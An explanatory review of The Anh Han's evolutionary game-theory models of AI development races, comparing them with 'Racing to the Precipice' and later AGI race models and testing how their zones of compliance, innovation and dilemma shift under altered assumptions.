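# The Anh Han's idealised AI race models: comparison, reception and criticism

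## What do Han's race models say?

The Anh Han is a professor of computer science at Teesside University in England who builds mathematical models of competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI). In these models, teams race for a large prize that goes to whoever finishes first, and at each stage every team either follows safety precautions or skips them to move faster. Han and his co-authors use the models to work out when a race needs regulation and when regulation would do harm.

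Han took his doctorate in Lisbon in 2012, with a thesis on the evolution of cooperation, and then worked as a researcher in Brussels, according to his Teesside University profile. His main co-authors are Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco C. Santos from Lisbon and Tom Lenaerts from Brussels. Their work on AI races grew out of a 2018 grant to Han of 224,747 US dollars for a project on incentives for safety agreements. The grant came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Elon Musk had donated the money for this and nine other grants, according to Conn (2018), *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. Han had applied with Pereira and Lenaerts, according to a notice from Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* already includes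 a concern that runs through the later papers, that incentives should secure compliance "without undue restrictions that would slow down development".

The central paper is *To Regulate or Not*, which Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2020. Its 2019 preprint had "the race for AI supremacy" in the subtitle, while the journal version has "an Idealised AI Race". Han and his co-authors leave open whether an AI race is under way. They cite the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology that a belief can have real consequences whether or not it is true, so developers who believe in a race may cut corners to win it. They ask which races call for intervention, given that nobody has good data on the risks of a technology while it is still young.

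### The baseline race model

In the simplest version, two teams work in rounds, and the race takes W rounds on average if both work safely. In the preprint, W is a fixed number. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes the later version, in which the race continues after each round with probability ω, so W = 1/(1 − ω).

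In every round, each team chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the team forward at speed 1, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it at a speed s greater than 1, called the speed advantage. Each round, the market for intermediate products also yields a benefit b, which the teams split in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins the prize B, and teams that finish together share it.

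An unsafe team faces two risks. In a given round, outsiders may discover that it has skipped precautions, with probability p_fo (the detection probability). Nobody then uses its product, and it earns nothing in that round. The team may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. The probability of this setback is p_r (the setback risk) for a team that always plays UNSAFE, half of p_r for a team that plays UNSAFE half of the time, and zero for a team that always plays SAFE.

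Leaving the prize and the setback aside, one round pays a team as follows:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Team plays SAFE** | b/2 − c | p_fo·b + (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Team plays UNSAFE** | (1 − p_fo)·s·b/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 |

The upper right entry has two parts because a safe team gets the whole market if its unsafe rival is out of the market, and only the slower team's share otherwise. In the lower right entry, an undetected team gets b/2 if its rival also escapes detection and b if its rival is detected. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the expression shown.

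Han and his co-authors use "strategic options" to mean the two actions a team can choose in each round, SAFE and UNSAFE. A strategy, by contrast, is a plan for the whole race, and the main analysis has three. An always safe team plays SAFE in every round, an always unsafe team plays UNSAFE in every round, and a conditionally safe team plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous action.

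An always unsafe team finishes in W/s rounds, while two safe teams need W. To compare races of different lengths, the authors divide each team's total earnings by the number of rounds. A prize of B won in W/s rounds is worth sB/W per round, so speed raises both a team's chance of winning and the prize's value per round.

For example, one of the preprint's illustrations uses b = 4, c = 1, B = 10,000, W = 100, s = 1.5, p_fo = 0.5 and p_r = 0.6. In the table below, "round payoff" means the matching entry in the table above.

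| Team and rival | Average payoff per round | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe against always safe | B/(2W) + round payoff | 51.0 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | round payoff only | 1.8 |
| Always unsafe against always safe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + round payoff) | 60.5 |
| Always unsafe against always unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + round payoff) | 30.6 |

Two safe teams earn 51 each, while two unsafe teams earn only 30.6 each. But a team that expects its rival to be safe can earn even more by being unsafe, which leaves the safe rival with almost nothing.

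### How a strategy spreads

Han uses evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price developed in 1973 to explain contests between animals. In these models, a population of teams, 100 in most of the published examples, race against one another in pairs and tend to copy strategies that earn more. This copying is called social learning. The teams don't calculate the best move, as perfectly rational players would in conventional game theory.

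A team with payoff f_A compares itself with another team with payoff f_B and adopts that team's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))). The number β measures how much payoffs matter. At β = 0 the probability is one half whatever the payoffs are. When β is large, a team nearly always copies a more successful team and almost never copies a less successful one. Occasionally a team also tries a strategy at random. The authors assume this is rare enough that the population has usually settled on a single strategy before it happens again. The new strategy then either dies out or spreads to every team. The authors use the probabilities of these takeovers to calculate how much of the time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

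Their algebra only requires comparing two strategies for risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant over another if a single team using it is more likely to take over a population using the other than the reverse. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is the one with the larger sum of earnings against itself and against the other, which means it does better when half the rivals use each strategy. With the numbers above, always safe scores 51.0 + 1.8 = 52.8 and always unsafe scores 60.5 + 30.6 = 91.1. So unsafe work spreads, although everyone would earn more if all were safe.

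### The three zones of a short race

In a short race, the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the benefit b of a single round. The terms b and c are then small enough to ignore, which leaves two conditions.

One concerns welfare, by which the authors mean the average payoff of the racing teams. An all-safe population earns B/(2W) per round and an all-unsafe one (1 − p_r)·sB/(2W). Safety is collectively better when the first is larger, which is the case when

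p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Unsafe teams collect prizes s times as fast but keep them only with probability 1 − p_r, and the boundary is where these effects cancel out.

Whether safety also spreads depends on risk-dominance. A safe team gets its half of the prize against another safe team and none of it against an unsafe one, so its sum is B/(2W). An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, at the higher speed in both cases. That makes three halves, or 3sB/(2W), again multiplied by 1 − p_r. Safety spreads when

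p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

When s = 1.5, meaning an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the boundaries lie at risks of about 0.33 and 0.78. The compliance zone is above 0.78, where safe work is best for the teams as a group and spreads by itself. The innovation zone is below 0.33, where the risk is small enough that unsafe work is better for the group and also spreads by itself. In the dilemma zone between them, teams would be better off if all were safe, but copying the most successful teams leads them to unsafe work. The example with p_r = 0.6 falls in this zone. Raising the risk to 0.9 with everything else unchanged cuts the unsafe team's sum from 91.1 to 22.8, well below the safe team's 52.8, and moves the race into the compliance zone.

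Including conditionally safe teams does not change these boundaries. This is unexpected, because in standard repeated games of cooperation a player who reciprocates can deter cheating. In a short race, however, the conditionally safe team goes slower in the first round and falls behind its unsafe rival. Both then go at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and wins the whole prize.

The authors also consider the case where a setback hits the safe rival of an unsafe team. The short-race boundaries do not change in this case either, because a safe team that has lost the race can lose only its small earnings from each round.

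### More than two teams

With N teams in each race, the lower boundary remains 1 − 1/s. An all-safe group and an all-unsafe group both divide the prize by N, so N cancels out of the comparison.

The upper boundary moves. A safe team wins a share of the prize, B/N, only if every other team is safe as well. An unsafe team wins whatever the others do, and shares only with other unsafe teams: it gets all of B if it is the only one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on. Adding up these cases gives the sum H_N = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, and safety spreads only when

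p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

N·H_N is 3 for two teams, which gives the earlier formula, and about 11.4 for five. With s = 1.5, the boundary is 0.78 for two teams, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten, so the dilemma zone takes over nearly all of the compliance zone as the number of teams grows. Han and colleagues explain that each additional team raises the chance that at least one is unsafe, and one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

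### Long races

If the prize is far off, B/W is much smaller than b, and teams earn mostly from the individual rounds. Detection then affects which population earns more, but speed no longer does. An all-safe population earns more when p_r is above 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)), which is 0.33 for b = 4, c = 1 and p_fo = 0.5.

Suppose the actual risk is 0.2. Two unsafe teams would each earn 1.2 per round and two safe teams 1.0, so the group would gain from taking risks. But when a safe team meets an unsafe one, the safe team earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 0.96, because in half of the rounds the unsafe team is detected and the safe team takes the whole market. Safe behaviour therefore spreads, and welfare is lower than it could be. This is the reverse of the dilemma in the short race, and here the authors recommend encouraging risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less.

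The conditional strategy matters in a long race because losing the lead in one round does a team almost no harm. With s = 1.5 and no detection, conditionally safe teams are risk-dominant over always unsafe ones when the risk exceeds 0.25, while always safe teams are risk-dominant over them only when it exceeds 0.64.

### What the authors recommend

The models' policy advice for a short race is to enforce safety only in the dilemma zone. Rules would change nothing in the compliance zone, where teams are safe anyway, and would reduce welfare in the innovation zone. In some long races, regulators should instead encourage teams to take more risk. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers by the same authors in The Conversation, contrasts "AI sprints" with "AI marathons". It argues that the races due to end soonest are the most urgent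 to regulate, and that a single rule for all races would serve some badly.

Later papers extend the baseline model. In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues let safe teams slow down an unsafe rival, but only by slowing themselves by the same amount. If the penalty is large enough to stop the rival, it can no longer take the prize from a safe team. The upper boundary of the dilemma zone then drops to 1 − 1/s and the zone closes. However, punishing every risk-taker also suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low, a problem Han and colleagues do not find with rewards for safe teams. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) changes who competes with whom. Evenly connected networks gave much the same result as the baseline, but where a few teams had far more connections than the rest, unsafe work became markedly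 less common and there was less need for regulation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) runs the race as a laboratory task with human players.

The preprint presents its idealised model as a substitute for data that nobody has. Its introduction says that such a model helps one to see "what outcomes are possible under certain conditions". The authors call the model a baseline for others to extend, list several limitations, and offer it to policy makers as a tool for thinking about sanctions and rewards. Their conclusion goes further and calls it "directly useful" to policy makers. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, is more cautious about applying it. He writes that even a regulator who knew how long a race would last would still have to estimate the risk and the gain from cutting corners, and that the data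 for this usually do not exist early on. He suggests letting companies choose whether to sign binding safety agreements, with sanctions only for those that sign and then break them.

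## How do they compare with "Racing to the precipice", and who has used them?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described an AI race in which skimping on safety helps a team to win, seven years before the baseline race model appeared. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* printed it in 2016. Its model, here called the precipice model, is simpler than Han's and leads to different advice.

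### The precipice model

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and avoids disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so skill matters more when μ is larger. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is a lot if μ is 1 and little if μ is 10.

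Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss at a safety level of μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if that number is above 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams choose 1/5, which gives an 80% risk.

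If every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This is worth doing as long as the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, so the leader lowers its own level to Δ/e and keeps it there. When μ = 1, the average gap is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At e = 1, the risk is therefore 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

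In the remaining case a team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and it takes more risk the weaker it is. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Setting | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
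| μ = 2, e = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which surprised the authors. Less enmity and a larger role for skill always reduce it. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

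Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust between teams, sharing technology and merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

### Where the two models differ

| | Precipice model | Baseline race model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Any level from 0 to 1 | SAFE or UNSAFE |
| Timing | One choice | A choice in every round |
| How teams choose | Best reply to rivals (Nash equilibrium) | Social learning |
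| Differences between teams | Capability | Strategy only |
| Who suffers a disaster | All teams | The unsafe team |
| Information about capabilities | Three cases | Absent |
| Effect of speed | Decides who wins | Decides who wins and brings the prize sooner |
| Measure of the outcome | Probability of disaster | Average payoff of the teams |

The effect of speed explains the largest disagreement between the models. In the precipice model, somebody always builds the AI and nobody gains from having it earlier, so cutting corners can only change which team wins, at the risk of destroying the prize. If all teams choose the same safety level, each team's expected payoff is that level multiplied by 1 − e(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. This increases with safety for any n and any e up to 1, so full safety is always best for the group. For two teams with e = 1 and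 μ = 1, full safety is worth 0.5 to each, while the equilibrium without information is worth 0.25.

In the baseline model, speed benefits the group because payoffs are counted per round. The innovation zone depends on this. If Han and his co-authors had compared earnings per race, two unsafe teams in a short race would each earn (1 − p_r)B/2 and two safe teams would each earn B/2, so safety would be best at any risk above zero.

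Social learning matters because it determines which of two possible equilibria occurs at high risk in Han's short race. Perfectly rational teams could end up in either one. Working safely is a best reply to a safe rival once p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 for s = 1.5. But working unsafely remains the best reply to an unsafe rival at almost any risk, since a safe team would be certain to lose the prize. A Nash analysis would therefore leave the outcome above 0.67 undetermined. With social learning, the boundary between the two outcomes is at 0.78.

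The models also treat a shared disaster differently. In Han and colleagues' model, sharing the setback changes nothing in a short race, because the losers have almost nothing left to lose. This corresponds to an enmity of e = 1 in the precipice model. At lower enmity, the losers would benefit from the winner's success, which gives every team a reason to be careful that the baseline model lacks.

### What later models change

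In the precipice model, any lead in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with a chance of winning that grows with the lead. How steeply it grows depends on a number m, the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5 and a 73% chance at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the chance approaches certainty for any lead, as in the precipice model.

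This changes the result about information. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are almost level and cut safety drastically. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is highly decisive. They expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high in the final stage of a race, so they favour openness early on. Like the precipice model, the baseline model is all-or-nothing, because a team only slightly faster than its rival still takes the whole prize.

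*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states that learn as they go. In each period, a state can deploy a technology or wait to understand it better. More powerful versions are more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that has fallen behind waits if enmity is moderate or its chances of winning are poor, but gambles if enmity is high and it still has a reasonable chance. The strategies in Han's main analysis do not depend on who is ahead. However, Fernández Domingos and Han found a similar pattern in their experiment, where players who were behind chose UNSAFE more often.

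Stafford and colleagues also show that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version available if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle on more cautious behaviour. Reducing the risk per attempt from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall.

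Several models from 2026 concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks, and a catastrophe that hits all competitors. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared catastrophe need not restrain them. In the model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to succeed takes nearly everything. A catastrophe harms a player equally whether that player or the rival caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Players deploy even when they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the range of conditions in which they do so the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

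One of Tan's remedies is to make whoever deploys unsafe AGI privately liable. Unsafe teams in Han's models bear a private loss from the start, which is why safe work spreads when the setback risk is high enough. Tan's pessimism also depends on the race already being under way. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts, and restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the advantage of moving first.

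Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more mixed conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader slows down or stops to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both equilibria are possible, much as they would be for rational teams in Han's short race.

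Their model also helps to show where Han's innovation zone comes from. Both firms earn more when they advance equally, so if the risk is small enough, two firms that are level with safety research earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Caution is not always best for the firms, even though the disaster is shared, as in the precipice model. So Han's result that unsafe work can be best for the group requires that the group gains from speed, but not that setbacks are private.

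*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects risk. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes into speed and the risk rises, which agrees with Han's finding that extra teams widen the dilemma zone. Beyond a certain number, the firms in the model race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

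The effect of extra competitors is not settled, though. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the same authors, the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause premature deployment but can also make firms wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experience.

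Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why labs race. Each lab wants to beat the others to the prize, and each counts only part of the danger that its own speed creates. In the main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to about 4%.

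Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of that gap in probability. If the other cause is removed first, the contest accounts for less of the gap, and its average share over both orders is 65%. With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, that average is 44%. These figures illustrate a mechanism but do not measure it. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose the assumed speed.

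### Who has used Han's models

If the prize drives the race, sharing it should make the race safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examine one way to share it, the Windfall Clause proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020. Under this clause, firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack considered both the precipice model and Han's for their analysis.

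Bova and colleagues cite Han's results in their introduction to show that the problem is not limited to perfectly rational firms, since firms that learn from one another also often ignore safety unless policy gives them a reason not to. Their summary omits the innovation zone, where ignoring safety is better for the group. Elsewhere they list his papers among policy proposals and among studies of what else competitors can do, such as monitoring or punishing one another.

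They describe Han's model as "also amenable" to an analysis of the Windfall Clause but build on the precipice model. They argue that the precipice model is simple enough for their main conclusions to hold in a wide family of similar models, and that it has all the features they need to show the benefits of developing AI safely. The clause also fits into its equations, because donating profits affects the firms' choices in the same way as reducing enmity. If the winner gives everything away, a firm no longer cares who wins, and all firms choose full safety. In their main example, with two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, firms gain from pledging to do this as long as they consider the donations at most about 40% as bad as a disaster.

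Han's model has no enmity, but prize-sharing fits into it as well. Suppose that two teams must divide a fraction τ of the prize equally, whoever wins. In a short race, the baseline equations then put the upper boundary of the dilemma zone at

p_r = 1 − 1/((3 − 2τ)s).

With s = 1.5, the upper boundary is 0.78 if the winner keeps everything, 0.67 if the teams share half the prize and 0.33 if they share all of it. At 0.33 it meets the lower boundary, so the dilemma zone disappears. This supports Bova and his co-authors' view that the model suits the question.

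The extensions to incentives, networks and laboratory experiments all come from Han and his collaborators, who also wrote the article in The Conversation, so this work is evidence of an active research programme but not of adoption by others. Other papers that model AI races refer to the precipice model more often than to Han's. Fudenberg and Koh, Gan and Tan all discuss it in their reviews of earlier work without mentioning Han. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the precipice model in their references but not Han's work, and Stafford and colleagues list neither.

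This may be partly because these authors model rational players, while Han models social learning. But Fudenberg and Koh ask whether the threat of racing later can persuade firms to hold back now, which is close to what Han's conditionally safe strategy tests. In Han's baseline model, the threat works in some long races but fails in short ones, where an early lead is decisive. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

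## Which simplifications drive the results?

Han's policy advice depends on where the boundaries between the three zones lie, and those boundaries depend on simplifications. Several of the simplifications his group acknowledges make little difference. However, the compliance zone depends on assuming that teams are either fully safe or fully unsafe, and the innovation zone depends on averaging payoffs per round and ignoring everyone outside the race.

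### The limits the authors acknowledge

In the baseline model, a team that always works safely never fails. Real projects also fail for reasons unrelated to safety, but if every team has the same extra chance of failing, all payoffs shrink in the same proportion. The better strategy keeps a smaller advantage, so teams copy it less reliably. This is equivalent to lowering β, which measures how much payoffs matter, and it does not move any boundary. The setback risk p_r therefore stands for the additional risk from cutting corners. As explained earlier, a setback that also hits the rival does not move the short-race boundaries either.

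The assumption of equal speed is a more serious limit. In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues acknowledge that teams with the same strategy always move equally fast in their model, although a rich company may be much faster than a poor one. Suppose one team is twice as fast as its rival when both work safely, and cutting corners makes either of them s = 1.5 times as fast. The slower team cannot catch up even by working unsafely, so the leader need not cut corners to protect its lead. By the baseline equations, the leader gains from unsafe work only when the risk is below 1 − 1/s, and the dilemma between these two teams disappears. If the leader is only 1.2 times as fast, the slower team can overtake it by cutting corners, and the dilemma returns.

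Cimpeanu and colleagues relax a related assumption, that each team is equally likely to race against any other. Evenly connected networks, in this case grids where each team races only its four or eight neighbours, made little difference. Scale-free networks, in which most teams have few rivals and a handful have very many, reduced unsafe work at almost all the settings they tried, in both short and long races. The reduction was stronger when a team's rivals also tended to race each other.

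"Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings" concludes that regulators might influence a whole industry by targeting a minority of its members. But the teams in the paper's networks differ only in how many rivals they have. They all have the same speeds and costs, so the results don't show what happens when one team is richer or more skilled than the others. The model also leaves out conditionally safe teams.

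Han and his co-authors also acknowledge that giving teams only two options, SAFE and UNSAFE, is a limit of the model. They propose a later model in which teams choose how many precautions to take and adjust their speed as the race goes on. In the baseline equations, a team that plays UNSAFE in a tenth of the rounds runs a tenth of the risk, which gives some idea of what would change.

In a short race with B = 10,000, W = 100 and s = 1.5, a risk of 0.9 is well inside the compliance zone. If we ignore the small terms b and c, the per-round payoffs a strategy earns against its rival and against its own kind sum to 50 for always safe and 22.5 for always unsafe, so always safe spreads. A team that cuts corners in one round out of ten has an average speed of 1.05 and a risk of only 0.09. It still wins the whole prize from a safe rival, so it earns about 96 per round against that rival and 48 against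 its own kind. Its sum is about 143, far more than 50, so occasional corner-cutting spreads in the same race where always unsafe does not.

The same reasoning then favours a team that cuts corners in two rounds out of ten, and so on. Full safety becomes competitive again only once teams are cutting corners in about 85% of the rounds. This calculation is not Han's, but it casts doubt on his advice that high-risk races can be left alone. That advice depends on teams being unable to cut corners gradually, and on a very small lead being enough to win the whole prize.

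Allowing intermediate levels of safety has much less effect on what is best for the group. At s = 1.5, some mixture of safe and unsafe rounds is best for risks between 0.25 and 0.5, but it earns the teams at most about 4% more than the better of the two extremes.

Han and colleagues' paper on incentives (PLOS ONE, January 2021) also mentions that a team may skip a precaution by accident. A rival that copies the team's last action would then retaliate, possibly for a long time. The paper suggests adding apology and forgiveness to the model.

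### Why averaging per round matters

The next three calculations are not Han's either. Each changes one assumption in his equations and keeps the rest.

The innovation zone almost disappears if we count earnings per race instead of per round. In the example above, at zero risk, each team earns 75 per round if both are unsafe and 50 if both are safe, but 5,000 per race either way. If we include b = 4 and c = 1, with no detection, unsafe work is better for the group only at risks below 0.01.

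The upper boundary also moves if teams copy whoever earns most per race. A safe team's sum is then B/2 and an unsafe team's is (1 − p_r) × 3B/2, so safety spreads when the risk exceeds two thirds, regardless of the speed advantage s. The dilemma zone runs from about 0 to 0.67, compared with 0.33 to 0.78 in the original calculation. If teams copy whoever earns most per round while the public cares about the total, it runs from about 0 to 0.78.

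The defence of the per-round average is that finishing sooner has value. A company can start on its next product, and patients get a new medicine earlier. If a team goes straight from one race to another of equal value, its earnings per round determine how much it earns in the long run, so they are the right measure. That assumption fits a series of ordinary products better than a contest for lasting supremacy in a field, because a team would not expect to win such a contest every few years.

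The per-round average also penalises delay heavily. If a safe race takes three years and an unsafe one takes two, the average reduces the prize's value by a third for the extra year, so unsafe work is worthwhile up to a risk of 0.33. If a year's delay reduces the prize's value by only 10%, the boundary is at 0.10. A smaller innovation zone therefore remains wherever delay reduces the prize's value, and its size depends on how large that loss is.

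### Who bears the losses

In the paper on incentives, Han and colleagues contrast AI with climate change, where everyone shares the risk. They describe the risk from AI as "more directed towards individual developers or users than collective ones". But their equations include only the developers' losses, so even harm to users from an unsafe product does not affect the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model a disaster that affects all the competing states.

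Outsiders are easy to add to the short race. Suppose that whenever an unsafe team suffers a setback, people outside the race lose k times what a safe team earns, with both amounts averaged per round. Measured in units of a safe team's earnings, an unsafe team is then worth (1 − p_r)s to itself and costs outsiders k·p_r. Safety is better overall when 1 is larger than (1 − p_r)s − k·p_r, which means

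p_r > (s − 1)/(s + k).

If outsiders lose nothing (k = 0), the lower boundary is the original 1 − 1/s. At s = 1.5, it falls from 0.33 to 0.20 if outsiders lose as much as a safe team earns, and to 0.04 if they lose ten times as much. The upper boundary stays at 0.78 because teams copy each other based on their own earnings. Most of what Han calls the innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma zone.

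Outsiders can also gain from AI, and an unsafe team brings them those gains sooner. If every success gives outsiders ten times what the team earns and every setback harms them by ten times a safe team's earnings, the lower boundary rises again to 0.21. Counting outsiders therefore favours caution only when the possible harm to them is large compared with what they gain from getting the technology earlier.

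The table shows the boundaries for s = 1.5 under each assumption.

| Assumption | Unsafe work is better overall below | Safe work spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Earnings counted per race | about 0 | 0.67 |
| Outsiders lose as much as a safe team earns (k = 1) | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Outsiders lose ten times as much (k = 10) | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Outsiders lose ten times as much and gain ten times a team's earnings from success | 0.21 | 0.78 |

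### What safety costs

The cost of safety, c, is too small to matter in a short race, but in a long race it largely determines whether unsafe work is better for the group. With b = 4, two safe teams each receive 2 per round from the market, so the usual value c = 1 means that safety takes half of each team's revenue.

If outsiders detect unsafe work in one round out of ten (p_fo = 0.1), unsafe work is better for the group at any risk below 0.49. If safety costs a tenth of revenue instead of half (c = 0.2), it is better only at risks below 0.09. Without detection, the boundary is 2c/b, the share of revenue spent on safety.

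A higher detection rate can remove the case for unsafe work. The earlier example of a long race that was too safe had p_fo = 0.5 and c = 1. Two unsafe teams would earn at most 1.5 each per round, because the market rejects their products whenever outsiders detect the unsafe work. Two safe teams would earn 1.0 each if c = 1, but 1.8 if c = 0.2. With the cheaper precautions, unsafe work is worse for the group however low the risk, and a regulator who followed the advice to monitor less would make the teams worse off.

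### Sanctions and voluntary commitments

Han's group uses the innovation zone to argue for restraint in regulation. They wrote in The Conversation that reluctance to regulate AI "may actually be justified" because regulation might stifle innovation. In the paper on incentives, punishment that slows both teams equally does not change the innovation zone. Over-regulation occurs when punishment slows the punished team a lot and the punishing team only a little.

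For example, suppose that punishing reduces a safe team's speed from 1 to 0.7 and its unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The safe team now wins. By the model's equations, punishing teams take over even when the risk is zero, and each team's earnings fall from 75 per round to 50. The authors call this loss over-regulation. Each team still collects 5,000 per race, so the loss comes from races taking longer. The warning is persuasive if the delay does serious harm and the risk to outsiders is small. Otherwise, the same sanctions may improve matters.

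The group's preference for rewards has the same weakness. In the paper on incentives, some safe teams speed up other safe teams by slowing themselves down. These rewarding teams can displace unsafe ones, but they never last, because a safe team that accepts help without giving any does better. At low risk, unsafe teams then displace those safe teams, so rewards do not change the outcome in the innovation zone.

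The authors therefore call rewards the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and suggest strong sanctions for technologies known to be high-risk, such as new aircraft and medical products. But in the dilemma zone, they find punishment at least as effective as rewards, unless rewards are both costly to give and very efficient. If the innovation zone is small, the main reason for preferring rewards under uncertainty is weak.

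*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) offers another way to protect innovation. Before a race, each team can pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team breaks its pledge, its rival or an outside body such as the European Union punishes it by slowing it down. A team that refuses to pledge can work unsafely without penalty. In the model, this improves safety in the dilemma zone more than punishment alone does, without suppressing unsafe work in the innovation zone.

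In the main version of the model, teams willing to pledge work unsafely when their rival refuses, so a team cannot exploit a safe rival by refusing. With the numbers used above, two teams that pledge and keep their word earn 50 per round each. If either refuses, both earn 75 × (1 − p_r). Leaving aside the cost of making a pledge, and assuming that sanctions deter false ones, a team earns more by pledging when the risk exceeds 0.33, the same threshold above which safety is better for the two teams as a group.

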